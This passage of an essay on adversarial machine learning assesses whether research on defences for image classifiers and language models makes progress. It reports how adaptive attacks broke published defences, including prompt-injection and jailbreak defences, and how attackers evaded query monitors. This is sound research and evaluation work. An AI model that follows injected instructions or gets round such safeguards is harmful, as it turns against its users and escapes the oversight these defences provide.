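| k-Winners-Take-All plus adversarial training | Tramèr and colleagues | 50% | 0.16% |
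| Error-correcting codes | Tramèr and colleagues | 57% | under 5% |
| ME-Net plus adversarial training | Tramèr and colleagues | 50% | 32% |
| Mixup inference on an adversarially trained network | Tramèr and colleagues | 57% | 44% |

Where some accuracy remained, most of it probably came from adversarial training. Mixup inference raised the accuracy of the underlying network from 42.5% to 43.9%. The other three combinations did worse than adversarial training alone, which gave close to 50% in the 2018 comparison and over 40% on ME-Net's type of network. This is probably because the added mechanism weakened the attack that the developers used for training, so the network was trained on weak adversarial examples.

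All thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues tested failed, but this does not give a failure rate for the whole field. They chose defences to illustrate different ideas, and dropped any that they expected to fail in the same way as one already on the list. Even if the sample had been random, thirteen failures would be compatible with up to about one defence in five being sound. However, Tramèr and colleagues did not pick the cases after seeing the results, and expert reviewers had accepted the papers proposing all thirteen defences.

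### Why the original tests misled

Some designers tested their defences with weak attacks. One popular attack took a single step, and its inventors had meant it to illustrate how networks behave rather than to serve as a strong test. Others used a good attack but stopped it too soon. The designers of a defence called ensemble diversity reported 48% accuracy with perturbations limited to ε = 0.01. When Tramèr and colleagues ran much the same attack with larger steps and for longer, accuracy fell to 10%, and further attempts brought it to zero. Designers also reused attacks that had broken earlier defences and called them adaptive, without adapting them to the new defence.

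The more interesting error involved the gradient, which tells an attacker how the network's error would respond to a small change in each colour value. Most attacks use it to choose changes that increase the error. Some defences in effect made the error change in steps, like a staircase, so the gradient was zero almost everywhere. Others added randomness, so the gradient seemed to point in a different direction at each step of the attack. The adversarial examples still existed, and a better attack could find them. Athalye and colleagues called this effect obfuscated gradients. Designers often produced it by accident and mistook the failure of their attack for evidence that their defence was strong.

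A careful reader could sometimes have spotted the mistake in the published figures. The paper proposing the error-correcting-code defence reported nearly 40% accuracy against attacks that could change each colour value by up to 0.5 (ε = 0.5) on a scale from 0 to 1. An attacker with that much freedom can turn every picture the same plain grey, and because CIFAR-10 has ten equally common classes, no network can then be more than 10% accurate. Accuracy above 10% therefore showed that the attack had failed, but the paper cited the results as evidence that the defence was robust.

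Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques to break the thirteen defences, and described the problem as "methodological rather than technical". So the designers could have found the evidence against their defences themselves, and their programme was not stagnant in Branahl's sense.

### Carlini's diagnosis

Nicholas Carlini, who took part in all three rounds, had expected to find that defences had "undeniably" improved by 2020. After the third round, he wrote in *Are adversarial example defenses improving?* (Carlini, 2020) that he did not know whether they had. He credited designers with at least trying to attack their own defences, but he worried that the defences were failing for the same reasons as in 2018. Some designers even argued at length that they had avoided obfuscated gradients, and he found that they were wrong in every case.

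In an earlier talk, *Making and Measuring Progress in Adversarial Machine Learning*, he had suggested measuring progress by how much researchers had learned rather than how much robustness they had gained. By that measure, a broken defence can still count as progress if researchers learn from it. He matched four groups of broken defences from 2016 to 2018 with a lesson each, the last being obfuscated gradients, but for 2019 he put only question marks. In 2020 he wrote that the thirteen new failures held no deep new lesson either. This is fairly close to Lakatos's complaint about degenerating programmes.

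Carlini named several causes. Proper evaluation is difficult, especially for people trained in machine learning rather than security, because they are not used to thinking like attackers. Qualified reviewers are scarce. Each main conference was receiving between fifty and a hundred defence papers, so some were bound to be assigned to reviewers who had never evaluated a defence. Designers also have little reason to test their own defences thoroughly, because someone who spends six months building a defence and then breaks it has a negative result, which is hard to publish.

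These causes can leave a conference with mostly broken defences even if everyone is honest. Suppose designers develop 75 defences for a conference and only five work (the numbers are invented). If the designers' own tests miss the flaw in 30% of the other 70, 21 broken defences will look as good as the five that work. A reviewer who relies on the reported figures will then see 26 promising defences, about four in five of which are broken.

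Carlini also blamed reviewers for expecting defences to work under every threat model, which encourages designers to claim too much. He wanted conferences to accept more papers on defences that work well against a restricted attacker. If designers state the restriction at the start, new attacks can still refute their claim, unlike the claim left by Birch's repair in the invented example.

### Guidelines, AutoAttack and RobustBench

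The field's first organised response was a paper of advice, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), by Carlini and many collaborators. It includes a checklist of common errors, under which designers should state a precise threat model, try adaptive attacks, and check that accuracy falls as the attacker's allowance grows. The paper warns that the items are "neither necessary nor sufficient" and that following them blindly would probably do harm. Designers did use the checklist. An appendix to *Learning to Defend by Learning to Attack* (2018), presumably from a later revision, goes through it item by item. It satisfies the item on adaptive attacks by naming one attack designed for that defence and two standard ones, which is little evidence of how hard anyone tried to break the defence.

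Another approach was to take the choice of attack away from the defence's designer. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, combined four attacks into a package called AutoAttack, which needs no tuning. A defence fails on an image if any of the four attacks succeeds. They ran AutoAttack on more than 50 networks from 35 papers. For 48 of the 49 networks whose defences involved no randomness, accuracy was lower than the designers had reported, and for 13 the gap exceeded ten percentage points.

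Of the 25 CIFAR-10 networks that Croce and Hein tested at a perturbation limit of exactly 8/255, sixteen had a robust accuracy within six percentage points of the reported figure, and the other nine fell more than eleven points short. Most designers had evidently overestimated the robustness of their defences slightly, but a large minority had tested theirs far too weakly to measure it.

AutoAttack is still a fixed test, so it can miss weaknesses in a defence. Tramèr and colleagues noted that it had only partly broken two defences that they broke completely, and that it could not be applied directly to detectors. For one network with the k-Winners-Take-All defence, the designers reported 52.4% accuracy under attack. AutoAttack lowered this to 18.5%, and a simple adaptation of one of its components lowered it to 7.4%.

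RobustBench, a public leaderboard, added some protection against this problem. Croce and colleagues run AutoAttack themselves on each submission, flag results that look unreliable, and invite outsiders to send in stronger attacks. An earlier site, RobustML, relied entirely on volunteers to test defences, and too few came forward. RobustBench also excludes defences that lack usable gradients, use randomness, or solve an optimisation problem each time they classify an image. Croce and colleagues argued that these features usually hamper the attack without making the network much more robust. They admitted that the restrictions could bias the leaderboard, since randomness can also provide real protection, as it does in randomized smoothing, but they accepted this risk to avoid publishing inflated figures. *VanillaBench* (2026) describes RobustBench as still the most widely used standardized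 benchmark in the field.

### What survived

Adversarial training was the main defence that survived. Madry's group had reported 47.0% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, and AutoAttack reduced this to 44.0% about three years later. This was a reasonable test of whether the network could resist attacks that its designers had not used, although two of AutoAttack's four components were refinements of the attack used in training. The other two worked on different principles, and neither did better on its own. In 2020 the best entries on RobustBench were still variants of adversarial training, with improvements such as extra training data.

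Adversarial training had drawbacks from the start. Madry's network classified 87% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with about 95% for an ordinary network. Athalye and colleagues pointed out that the method was hard to use on ImageNet, and that training against one kind of change to an image gave only limited protection against others.

Certified defences survived too, because a correct proof holds against every attack within its stated limits. Proofs also give a lower bound on robust accuracy, which attacks alone cannot provide. For one MNIST network, the proof guaranteed at least 93.32% robust accuracy, and AutoAttack showed that the true figure was at most 93.96%. The guarantees were much weaker on harder images. Croce and Hein judged that certified defences could not yet match adversarial training on CIFAR-10 when the attacker could make large changes. Still, in a 2022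 talk, *A crisis in adversarial machine learning*, Carlini named certified robustness on ImageNet as the result that had surprised him most. He also complained that researchers were still publishing defences that undergraduates could break.

Even the defences that survived offered far less protection than other areas of security expect. In another talk, *Lessons Learned from Evaluating the Robustness of Defenses to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini compared them with ciphers. Cryptographers aim to limit an attacker's chance of success to about 1 in 2¹²⁸, and consider a cipher broken if someone doubles that chance. The best defences against adversarial examples left the attacker a chance of about 1 in 2.

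These defences also addressed a threat that few real systems faced. Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020), who had full access to deployed systems with millions of users, concluded in *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* that no known defence, broken or not, gave any guarantee against the most likely attacks. Most real attackers cannot make tiny changes to the pixels a model receives, and those who can have no reason to keep the changes tiny. Evtimov and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers made a self-driving car stop or leave its lane by projecting false images onto the road. Such projections can fool even a network with excellent robust accuracy against pixel changes of up to 8/255.

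## How far did adversarial robustness get, and was the field degenerating?

Outsiders can follow the progress of adversarial training through robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 when an attacker may change each colour value by up to 8/255. Researchers have measured this in much the same way since 2018. The table gives the best network of each year on the RobustBench leaderboard. Each figure is the lowest accuracy anyone has found for that network, which may be below what its designers first reported.

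| Year | Best robust accuracy | Accuracy on unaltered images | Main ingredients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 44.04% | 87.14% | Madry's original recipe |
| 2019 | 59.53% | 89.69% | Extra unlabelled photographs |
| 2020 | 65.87% | 91.10% | Extra photographs and a much larger network |
| 2021 | 66.56% | 92.23% | Extra photographs and more varied copies of the training images |
| 2022 | 65.79% (no new record) | 91.58% | A redesigned network |
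| 2023 | 71.07% | 93.27% | 50 million synthetic images and a redesigned network |
| 2024 | 73.71% | 93.68% | 300 million synthetic images and a larger network |

All seven networks used adversarial training. Robust accuracy rose by almost 22 percentage points in the first two years and by less than 8 in the next four. Over the six years, the best network's error rate under attack fell from 56% to 26%. The latest best network also misclassifies about 6% of unaltered images.

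### A record that did not last

Some publications give a higher figure for 2024. Amini and colleagues took the network that scored 73.71% and added a component called MeanSparse, which suppresses small variations in the network's internal signals. Its robust accuracy against AutoAttack, the standard package of attacks, rose to 75.28%, and *VanillaBench* still gave that figure in 2026. But an attack adapted to MeanSparse lowered it to 73.10%, slightly below the original network's 73.71%. The results on the other three RobustBench leaderboards for small pixel changes showed the same pattern.

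| Benchmark and limit on changes | Original network | With MeanSparse, under AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, lowest accuracy found |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per colour value | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean length 0.5 | 84.97% | 87.28% | 84.33% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 per colour value | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 per colour value | 59.56% | 62.12% | 58.92% |

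An earlier add-on, a block based on differential equations, did worse. In 2021 AutoAttack measured 71.28% robust accuracy for a network with this block, which would have remained the record until 2024. A further attack lowered that to 64.20%, below the 66.56% of the network the block was added to.

The leaderboard lists 98 defended networks for CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Only four have a lowest known accuracy more than one percentage point below their AutoAttack figure, and in all four the designers added or replaced a component to make the network more robust. The figures for plain adversarial training have hardly changed. That is good evidence for the method, but the leaderboard doesn't show how many people tried to break each network, and some figures may have held up because nobody was interested in trying.

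RobustBench has no entry newer than 2024. This may partly reflect a lack of upkeep, since in September 2025 Ecosyste.ms, a site that tracks open-source software, listed the project's last code update as March 2025. Research has continued elsewhere. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) proposes another component for adversarially trained networks and tests it on CIFAR-10 at the same limit of 8/255. It reports a gain of 4.99% for one small network under a combination of attacks. After MeanSparse, readers have good reason to wait until outsiders have attacked this component too before trusting the result.

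### What robustness costs

Robust accuracy does not measure how much accuracy a defended network loses on unaltered images. *VanillaBench* measures this loss by comparing all 186 defended networks on the four leaderboards with ordinary networks. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the defended networks are on average 12.0 points less accurate than the best ordinary network, which gets 99.5% right. Part of this gap exists because designers of defences tend to use older kinds of network. Compared with ordinary networks of the same or a similar design, the average loss is 7.6 points. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes instead of ten, the two gaps are 29.5 and 17.5 points. The 7.6- and 17.5-point figures are approximate because about half of the comparisons behind them use a similar design rather than the same one.

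The loss of accuracy on ordinary images has shrunk as robustness has risen, but even the network with the 2024 robustness record misclassifies about 6.3% of them, compared with 0.5% for the best undefended network.

Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how often attacks occur. An undefended network misclassifies nearly every attacked image, while the record-holder misclassifies about 26% of them. If all mistakes are equally harmful, the record-holder does better overall only when attackers have altered more than about 7% of the images. Few ordinary applications face so many attacks. A bank or an airport might accept the trade at a much lower rate of attack, because a successful attack there does far more harm than an ordinary error.

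### How much room is left

The team that trained the 2024 record-holder also tried to work out how far adversarial training could go. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained eight sizes of network on up to 100 million synthetic images, which came from generators of differing quality. They then fitted a formula to the loss L, a measure of the network's error that includes its performance under attack:

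L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E.

N is the number of adjustable weights in the network and D is the number of training images. The other letters are constants that the team estimated from the results, and B and E depend on how realistic the synthetic images are. A larger network shrinks the first term and more images shrink the second, but E remains no matter how large N and D get. The team estimates that robust accuracy would level off near 90% even with perfectly realistic images.

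One of the formula's predictions held up when tested, which matters because a formula with this many constants could fit past results and still fail to predict new ones. It implied that the leading network of early 2023 was too large for its computing budget, and that a smaller network trained on more images would do better. Bartoldson and colleagues trained one with 79 million weights instead of 267 million, using the same total compute, and it did slightly better, reaching 71.59% instead of 70.69%.

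The formula also suggests that applying more computation to current methods will not solve the problem. Matching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, which the paper equates to 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best chips of the time. The record-holder used a little over 10²¹, about a billionth of that number.

The human figure comes from a small experiment. The record-holder misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test images under AutoAttack, including those it got wrong without an attack. Three members of the research team labelled the altered versions of these images. Assuming they would have labelled the other 7,371 correctly, their average accuracy over the whole set would be 90.46%.

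They did so badly on the 2,629 images partly because some no longer matched their labels. The team used the three people's answers and GPT-4's to judge 727 images invalid, either because the object had become unrecognisable or because the image clearly showed something else. Without the invalid images, the network's accuracy rises to 79.49% and the human average to 96.46%. A limit of 8/255 was supposed to guarantee that the right answer stayed the same, but evidently it doesn't on images this small.

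The gap to the human figure of 90.46% shrank from 46.42 points in 2018 to 16.75 points in 2024, so researchers have closed about 64% of it. They had already closed 47% by 2020. At the average pace of 2020 to 2024, just under two points a year, closing the rest would take more than eight further years, and the scaling formula suggests that the pace will fall. Researchers have closed only 53% of the 2018 gap to a perfect score.

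Neither estimate of the ceiling is very secure. The formula extrapolates far beyond any network the team trained. The human study had three participants, all from the research team, and used images altered to fool a network. Images altered to fool people might have fooled them more often. The two estimates agree closely, which is somewhat reassuring, but with so few participants, part of the agreement may be luck.

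### Did anyone predict these gains?

Researchers can raise a score by trial and error, so the table of records does not by itself make the programme progressive in Lakatos's sense, which also requires that someone predicted something new. The best candidate for such a prediction is in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018), by Ludwig Schmidt and colleagues, which appeared before most of the gains.

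Adversarially trained networks resisted attacks on nearly all of their CIFAR-10 training images, but on fewer than half of the test images. To explain this gap, Schmidt and colleagues proposed that learning to resist attacks takes many more examples than learning to classify, and they proved this for some simple artificial problems.

An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose each item has 10,000 features, and each feature averages +1 in one class and −1 in the other, with random noise of standard deviation 5. A learner given one labelled item can multiply each feature of a new item by the same feature of the labelled one and add up the results. If the two items are in the same class, the total averages 10,000 with a standard deviation of about 2,600. It is negative, which would misclassify the new item, less than once in 10,000 tries, so one example is enough for ordinary classification.

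Now suppose an attacker can shift every feature by 0.5. The learner's weights are mostly noise, with an average size of about 4, so the attacker can lower the total by about 20,000 and cause an error almost every time. If the learner averages ten examples, much of the noise cancels and the weights shrink to an average size of about 1.5. The attacker can then lower the total by only about 7,500, and the classifier is right more than 99% of the time. Schmidt and colleagues proved that in a setting like this no learning method can avoid needing extra examples, and that the number needed grows roughly with the square root of the number of features.

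Yair Carmon and colleagues tested the idea on real images in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019). They first showed that the extra examples in the same artificial problem don't need labels. They then trained a network with 500,000 extra photographs that an ordinary classifier had labelled, and it set the 2019 record of 59.53%. Some of the improvement over Madry's 44.04% came from a better training objective. A network that used such an objective without the extra photographs scored 53.08%, so the photographs probably account for about six of the fifteen points.

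The 2020 record provides a cleaner comparison. The tables that Croce and colleagues distribute with the leaderboard's software list two networks of the same size from the same research group. The one trained with extra photographs scores 65.87%, and the one trained without them scores 57.14%.

More data helps with almost everything in machine learning, so the novel part of this prediction was the contrast between ordinary and robust accuracy. CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images were already enough for ordinary accuracy well above 95%, so background knowledge gave no reason to expect that they were far too few for robust accuracy on the same test. It was also surprising that photographs without human labels would work. I would count this as a confirmed novel prediction, but a modest one, because Schmidt and colleagues already knew about the gap they were trying to explain and gave no figure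 for how much the extra photographs would help.

The later records fit Schmidt's theory less well. From 2021, designers used synthetic images from generators trained on the same 50,000 training images. One such network reached 66.10% with 100 million synthetic images and no extra photographs. If networks had simply lacked information about the world, copies and blends of the old images should not have helped so much. The theory doesn't obviously explain this improvement, which people found mainly by trying it.

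*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas et al., 2019) proposed a second theory, that images contain faint patterns which people don't notice but which do indicate the class. Networks learn these "non-robust features" because they are useful, and an attacker can reverse them with tiny changes to the image. This theory led to a stranger prediction than the first: a network should be able to learn real patterns from adversarial examples alone, even when the labels look wrong to a person.

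Ilyas and colleagues altered each training image slightly so that an existing network assigned it to a different class, then labeled it with that class. A picture that still looked like a dog to a person might now be labeled "cat". They trained a new network on only these images and tested it on ordinary ones. When they chose the wrong classes at random, the new network classified about 63% of the test images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. In a harder version, they labeled each image with the class that came after its true class in the list, so a network that relied on what people see would have been wrong nearly every time. The network trained on these labels still classified about 44% of the test images correctly.

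This result is a better example of a novel prediction than Carmon's, because few people would have expected it without the theory. It does not show that all adversarial examples work this way. Preetum Nakkiran soon constructed some that carried no useful patterns, which he argued were just bugs. Researchers still disagree about the cause, as the title of *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) suggests. (Superposition is the idea that a network stores more features than it has neurons, so that the features overlap.) The theory has also contributed little to defence so far. The gains of the record-holders in the table came from data, size and training recipes, none of which depends on knowing whether Ilyas was right.

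### Was it the right problem?

Some critics accept all these results but think they answer a question of little practical importance. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), Justin Gilmer and colleagues examined the security scenarios that papers used to justify work on tiny changes. They found hardly any in which an attacker would need to keep the changes tiny. For example, papers often described someone subtly altering a stop sign to deceive a self-driving car, but that person could just as well cover the sign or knock it down.

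Gilmer and colleagues also pointed out that an attacker may not need to alter anything, because every network makes some mistakes on unaltered images. The 2024 record-holder misclassifies about one in sixteen, so an attacker who can submit twenty unrelated images has about a 73% chance of getting at least one past it. The chance is only about 10% for an undefended network with 99.5% accuracy, so adversarial training makes a network more vulnerable to this attacker.

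Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021) made a milder version of the complaint in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*. They agreed that simplified problems help drive progress but advised researchers not to focus too much on any one of them. They noted that malware does not have to resemble a harmless program as long as the detector misses it.

Resistance to tiny changes carries over only partly to other kinds of change, which helps the critics' case. In a demonstration by Croce and colleagues, an ordinary network recognised 74% of CIFAR-10 images with heavy artificial fog, while three adversarially trained networks recognised 39%, 31% and 22%. They add that adversarial training helps on average across all the corruption types in that test set, so fog is an unfavourable case.

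Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, found a similar limit with visible changes. Networks trained on photographs overlaid with geometric patterns coped with patterns of new shapes, but not with new colour schemes. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) concludes more generally that adversarial training "does not transfer across threat models". The hard core of the programme is that training on attacks yields resistance to unseen ones. The evidence for this is therefore good for new attacks within the same limit and rather weak beyond it.

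Zimmerli and colleagues also compared 36 existing models, most of them not trained to resist attacks, on six kinds of mostly visible alteration. Models trained on more data were harder to fool, but the improvement was slow. On their fitted line, the average attack success rate falls from about 36% for a model trained on 1.2 million images to 23% for one trained on 22 billion. Some of that difference comes from model size, because models trained on more data also tended to be larger. Schmidt's finding that resisting tiny changes takes much more data may extend to other attacks, but ordinary growth in training sets is unlikely to remove the problem.

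Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, blame the standard threat model for what they see as a stall in defence work. Reviewers let attackers assume full knowledge of a model and unlimited tries, but expect a defence to protect the model without help from the system around it. One published attack on a hospital's record-monitoring system assumed that a doctor or nurse knew either all of a week's access records or 30% of them, which is nearly 25,000. Eykholt and colleagues estimate that a doctor or nurse would see only about 140 and have to guess the rest. They also cite a study of a working phishing detector, in which the few evasion attempts used simple tricks such as blurring, cropping and misspelling rather than any method from the research literature.

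Their alternative is to watch for attackers who are still probing the model. In one experiment, a standard attack on an adversarially trained network always succeeded without monitoring, but succeeded in only 7 of 100 trials when a monitor checked for suspiciously similar queries. Attackers who suspected a monitor and took precautions succeeded in 25 of 100 trials, and those who took more precautions succeeded in nearly all, though they had to send many more queries. The monitor therefore failed against an adaptive attack, much as earlier defences had. Eykholt and colleagues reply that it still made attacks harder and gave the defender time to respond, which is what most security measures do.

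This is a fair point about deployed systems, but it counts less against the research programme than it might seem to. Limiting access to a model doesn't explain why it fails, and some models run on the attacker's own computer, where the defender can't monitor the queries. Because researchers also kept the same narrow threat model, with a limit of 8/255, for years, nobody could rescue a failed defence by quietly changing the problem, as the Birch group did in the invented example. A broader and more realistic target would have made the research more useful, but its progress would have been much harder to judge.

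### Degenerating, slow or misdirected?

Adversarial robustness is not stagnant in Branahl's sense, though "stalled" is a natural word for it. Branahl's category requires an outside obstacle to gathering evidence, and evidence here is easy to gather. In a tutorial for the RobustBench software, the first stage of a shortened AutoAttack takes about ten seconds on a batch of 50 images. Training a record-holding model takes more compute, but by Bartoldson's conversion, one chip can perform 10²¹ operations in about four weeks.

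The 10³⁰ operations needed to match people with present methods are out of reach, like the particle collider in Branahl's example. But without the collider, researchers can't find out whether they are right, whereas anyone with a better training method can test it on a small network this month and see whether it beats the curve. Because the field can run its decisive tests this easily, it has to accept the results.

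The case for calling the field degenerating is that attackers broke many defences soon after publication. *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* (2025) describes a cycle in which designers respond to particular attacks and attackers then find new ones. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, call progress slow even on "toy" problems like this one. The charge seems right for defences that add a component to a network. Even after the failures of 2018 and 2020, designers produced a defence in 2024 whose improvement disappeared once someone adapted an attack to it.

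Adversarial training has a better record. Its supporters kept the same hard core and the same threat model, and their results survived attacks they had not trained against. Schmidt's theory implied a gain that Carmon later found, and the scaling formula correctly indicated how to beat an existing record with the same compute. By Lakatos's conditions the programme is progressive, though it has been slow and its largest gains came early.

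Athalye and colleagues had already singled out adversarial training in early 2018, before the predictions about data and every later record in the table. This verdict therefore doesn't depend on picking the winner afterwards, which would make almost any field look progressive by leaving out whatever failed. A funder who backed adversarial training in early 2018, on that evidence alone, would have seen robust accuracy rise by almost 30 points.

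Whether the programme was misdirected depends on what the funder wanted. Lakatos complained that Carnap's followers had drifted from their original problem to problems of their own making. In adversarial robustness, the original problem came from Szegedy and colleagues, who discovered that barely visible changes could fool a network. People who wanted to understand that discovery were still working on it in 2024. People who wanted to protect real systems had drifted, because they spent years defending against a kind of attacker that Gilmer could hardly find in practice. The rise from 44% to 74% was real progress, but it addressed a problem that they mostly did not have.

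## Is research on jailbreak defences repeating the pattern?

Researchers now publish defences against jailbreaks much as they once published defences for image classifiers. A typical paper proposes one method, such as an extra stage of training or a program that screens messages, and reports how few attacks get past it. Outsiders can test that single claim. Companies, however, usually combine several protections around a model, so it can be hard to tell which of them worked.

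In 2025 Rando, Zhang and colleagues warned in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that this research could produce another decade without meaningful progress. They thought the move to language models had made a hard problem worse. Two of the four authors, Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr, had helped break thirteen image defences in 2020.

### Harder to define, solve and evaluate

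An attack on an image classifier succeeds if the classifier picks the wrong class, whereas a jailbreak succeeds if the model produces something harmful, and "harmful" has no formal definition. Even people can struggle to recognise harmful output, because a non-expert may not know whether a set of dangerous instructions would work.

The attacker also has no natural limits. Researchers limited changes to images because the right answer depends on the picture. If an attacker replaces a cat with a dog, the model is right to answer "dog". But a language model should never give certain answers, whatever the user types, so the attacker may use any input. Some researchers also let the attacker retrain the model. Others disagree about what counts as an attack, since a user who asks a model to repeat a harmful sentence gets harmful output without revealing any weakness.

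This vagueness makes Lakatos's criteria harder to apply. In the invented example, an outsider could see that the Birch group had narrowed its threat model. If a group never states a threat model, or defines "harmful" only through its scoring program, it can explain away a bad result by narrowing its claim without anyone noticing.

The problem is harder to solve for text because the methods that worked on images don't suit it. The automatic search in Madry's adversarial training works because colour values can change by small amounts and the network's error is a number. Text can only change by a word or fragment at a time, and there is no formula for harm. Rando and colleagues note that the strongest attacks therefore often come from people, and a designer can't call on people thousands of times inside a training loop. Certified defences have a similar problem, because a proof needs a limit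 on what the attacker can do.

Evaluation is harder too. Researchers usually ask a second language model to judge whether an answer is harmful. They also have to check that the defended model is still useful, because a model could block every attack by refusing every request. Companies update their models without announcing it, often to block an attack that someone has just reported, so other researchers may be unable to repeat an experiment.

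The paper appeared at ICML 2026 under a much harsher title, *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, but its argument had hardly changed. In the abstract, the warning that another decade of work "may fail" became "may be failing". Both versions contained the judgement that protection against the worst attacks had barely improved.

The two titles suggest different diagnoses. A field whose problems are getting harder to evaluate might be stagnant in Branahl's sense, while one that makes no progress despite plenty of work sounds degenerating. The second title also fits awkwardly with the argument it introduces, because if nobody can evaluate defences reliably, it is hard to know that they aren't improving. However, breaking a defence is much easier than proving that it works, and by 2026 researchers had broken many. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues retested twelve published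 defences in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) and reached attack success rates above 90% against most of them, although most of the original papers had reported rates near zero.

### Why the original tests missed this

Many designers test a defence on a fixed list of old attack prompts, often similar to the ones they trained it on. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that generates new attacks, calls low attack success rates on such lists "cheaply earned". In its tests, the detector PIGuard stopped every fixed attack on every model. When Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to PIGuard, 71% succeeded.

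*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) gives a smaller estimate of the gap. For one small model, the highest attack success rate, averaged over several defences, rose from 21.7% with fixed attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones. The fixed attacks covered 420 cases, while the adaptive ones covered only 40 cases chosen as vulnerable, so the choice of cases may explain part of the rise.

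Other designers run an automated attack but don't adapt it to their defence, or stop it too soon. Thorough searches take a lot of computation. One standard attack sends about 256,000 queries to a model to produce a single short piece of text. Even a good automated search can miss attacks that people find. On a selected set of scenarios, Nasr and colleagues' search succeeded 69% of the time, while the participants in their public contest, taken together, succeeded every time. Nasr and colleagues consider the testing of language-model defences worse than the testing of image defences was a decade earlier.

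The third fault arises when a defence filters answers with a model similar to the judge, because both will miss the same harmful answers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an unprotected model gives 200 harmful answers in 1,000 attempts, and that the judge detects 70% of harmful answers. If the same judge also serves as the filter, it blocks 140 of them and lets 60 through. It then detects none of those 60 when scoring the defence, so the paper reports an attack success rate of 0% when the true rate is 6%. If the filter also caught 70% but its errors were unrelated to the judge's, 60 harmful answers would still get through, but the judge would detect 42 of them and the paper would report 4.2%.

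Automated judges can also make defences look worse than they are. For *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), people labelled 6,642 answers that one judge had flagged as harmful, and rated only 1,437 of them harmful. Other judges did little better than chance at telling the harmful answers from the harmless ones. Because one judge had already flagged all of these answers, they were harder than average to classify, and judges probably do better on plain refusals. Still, in one comparison, the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest after correcting for judges' errors. *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (2026) likewise found, on fairly small models, that a reported success rate can depend more on the judge than on the attack.

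Nasr and colleagues checked their successful attacks by hand, so mistaken judges do not explain their results.

### Did the claims about unseen attacks hold?

Ten of the twelve retests involved prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material that a model reads, such as an email, to turn it away from its user's task. Only the other two concerned jailbreaks in the strict sense. The success of a prompt injection is usually easy to check, because the model either carries out the hidden instruction or doesn't. The difficulty of defining harm therefore cannot be the main reason that published defences fail.

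The defences fall into four broad families. Each relies on a premise about attacks its designers have not seen, and that premise is the claim to test for novelty. The table gives one or two examples from each family. The fixed-attack figure for PIGuard comes from *AutoDojo*, and Nasr and colleagues give the rest.

| Family | Premise about unseen attacks | Attack success in earlier or fixed tests | Attack success when adapted |
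|---|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions (Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching) | A model reminded of its user's task will stick to it | As low as 1% | Above 95% |
| Training on attacks (Meta SecAlign) | Training on varied attacks gives resistance to new ones | 2% | 96% |
| Separate detectors (PIGuard) | A classifier trained on known attacks will recognise new ones | 0% | 71% |
| Hidden checks (Data Sentinel) | An attacker cannot pass a check that relies on a secret | Near 0% | Every case |

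The premise failed in all four families. PIGuard was the most resistant of the detectors, since attacks on the other three succeeded more than 90% of the time. Secrecy evidently gave only modest protection to MELON, another defence that relied on a hidden check. Attacks on it succeeded 76% of the time even when the attacker did not know how it worked, and 95% of the time when the attacker did.

The second family has the same hard core as adversarial training for images. Nasr and colleagues blame these defences' failures on how designers applied the method. Madry's recipe generates a new attack at every training step, while these designers mostly trained on attacks prepared in advance. Image researchers had already learned that this shortcut fails. The retest therefore doesn't refute the narrower form of the hard core, but designers of text defences still need a practical way to search for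 strong attacks during training.

StruQ, SecAlign and Meta SecAlign are successive versions of a defence, so they can be judged as a series, as Lakatos would have wanted. Nasr and colleagues broke StruQ in every case they tried and Meta SecAlign, the latest version, in 96% of cases. One of those colleagues, Chawin Sitawarin, had helped to design StruQ. The claim of resistance to new attacks therefore failed for both the first and the latest version. By Lakatos's conditions, the series was theoretically progressive because each version made a claim that a test could refute, but it was not empirically progressive on resistance.

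Designers could fairly object that they never claimed to stop an attacker this determined. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) likewise presents its own retests as harder tests than the designers had set, not as corrections of their papers. That is fair to designers who claimed only to stop the attacks available at the time, but such a claim gives a buyer no reason to expect protection from the next attack. A better objection is that Nasr and colleagues gave the attacker ample computing power and did not set out to measure how hard each defence was to break. Some of the twelve defences may have made attacks considerably harder.

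Later results from other groups fit the pattern. In *Revisiting JBShield*, Derya and Sunar (2026) raised the attack success rate against a defence from a reported 0% to as much as 53%. They then proposed a replacement that held the rate to 7% in their own tests, but it now needs independent testing. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) describes two broader comparisons of nine defences each, and neither found one that was best everywhere.

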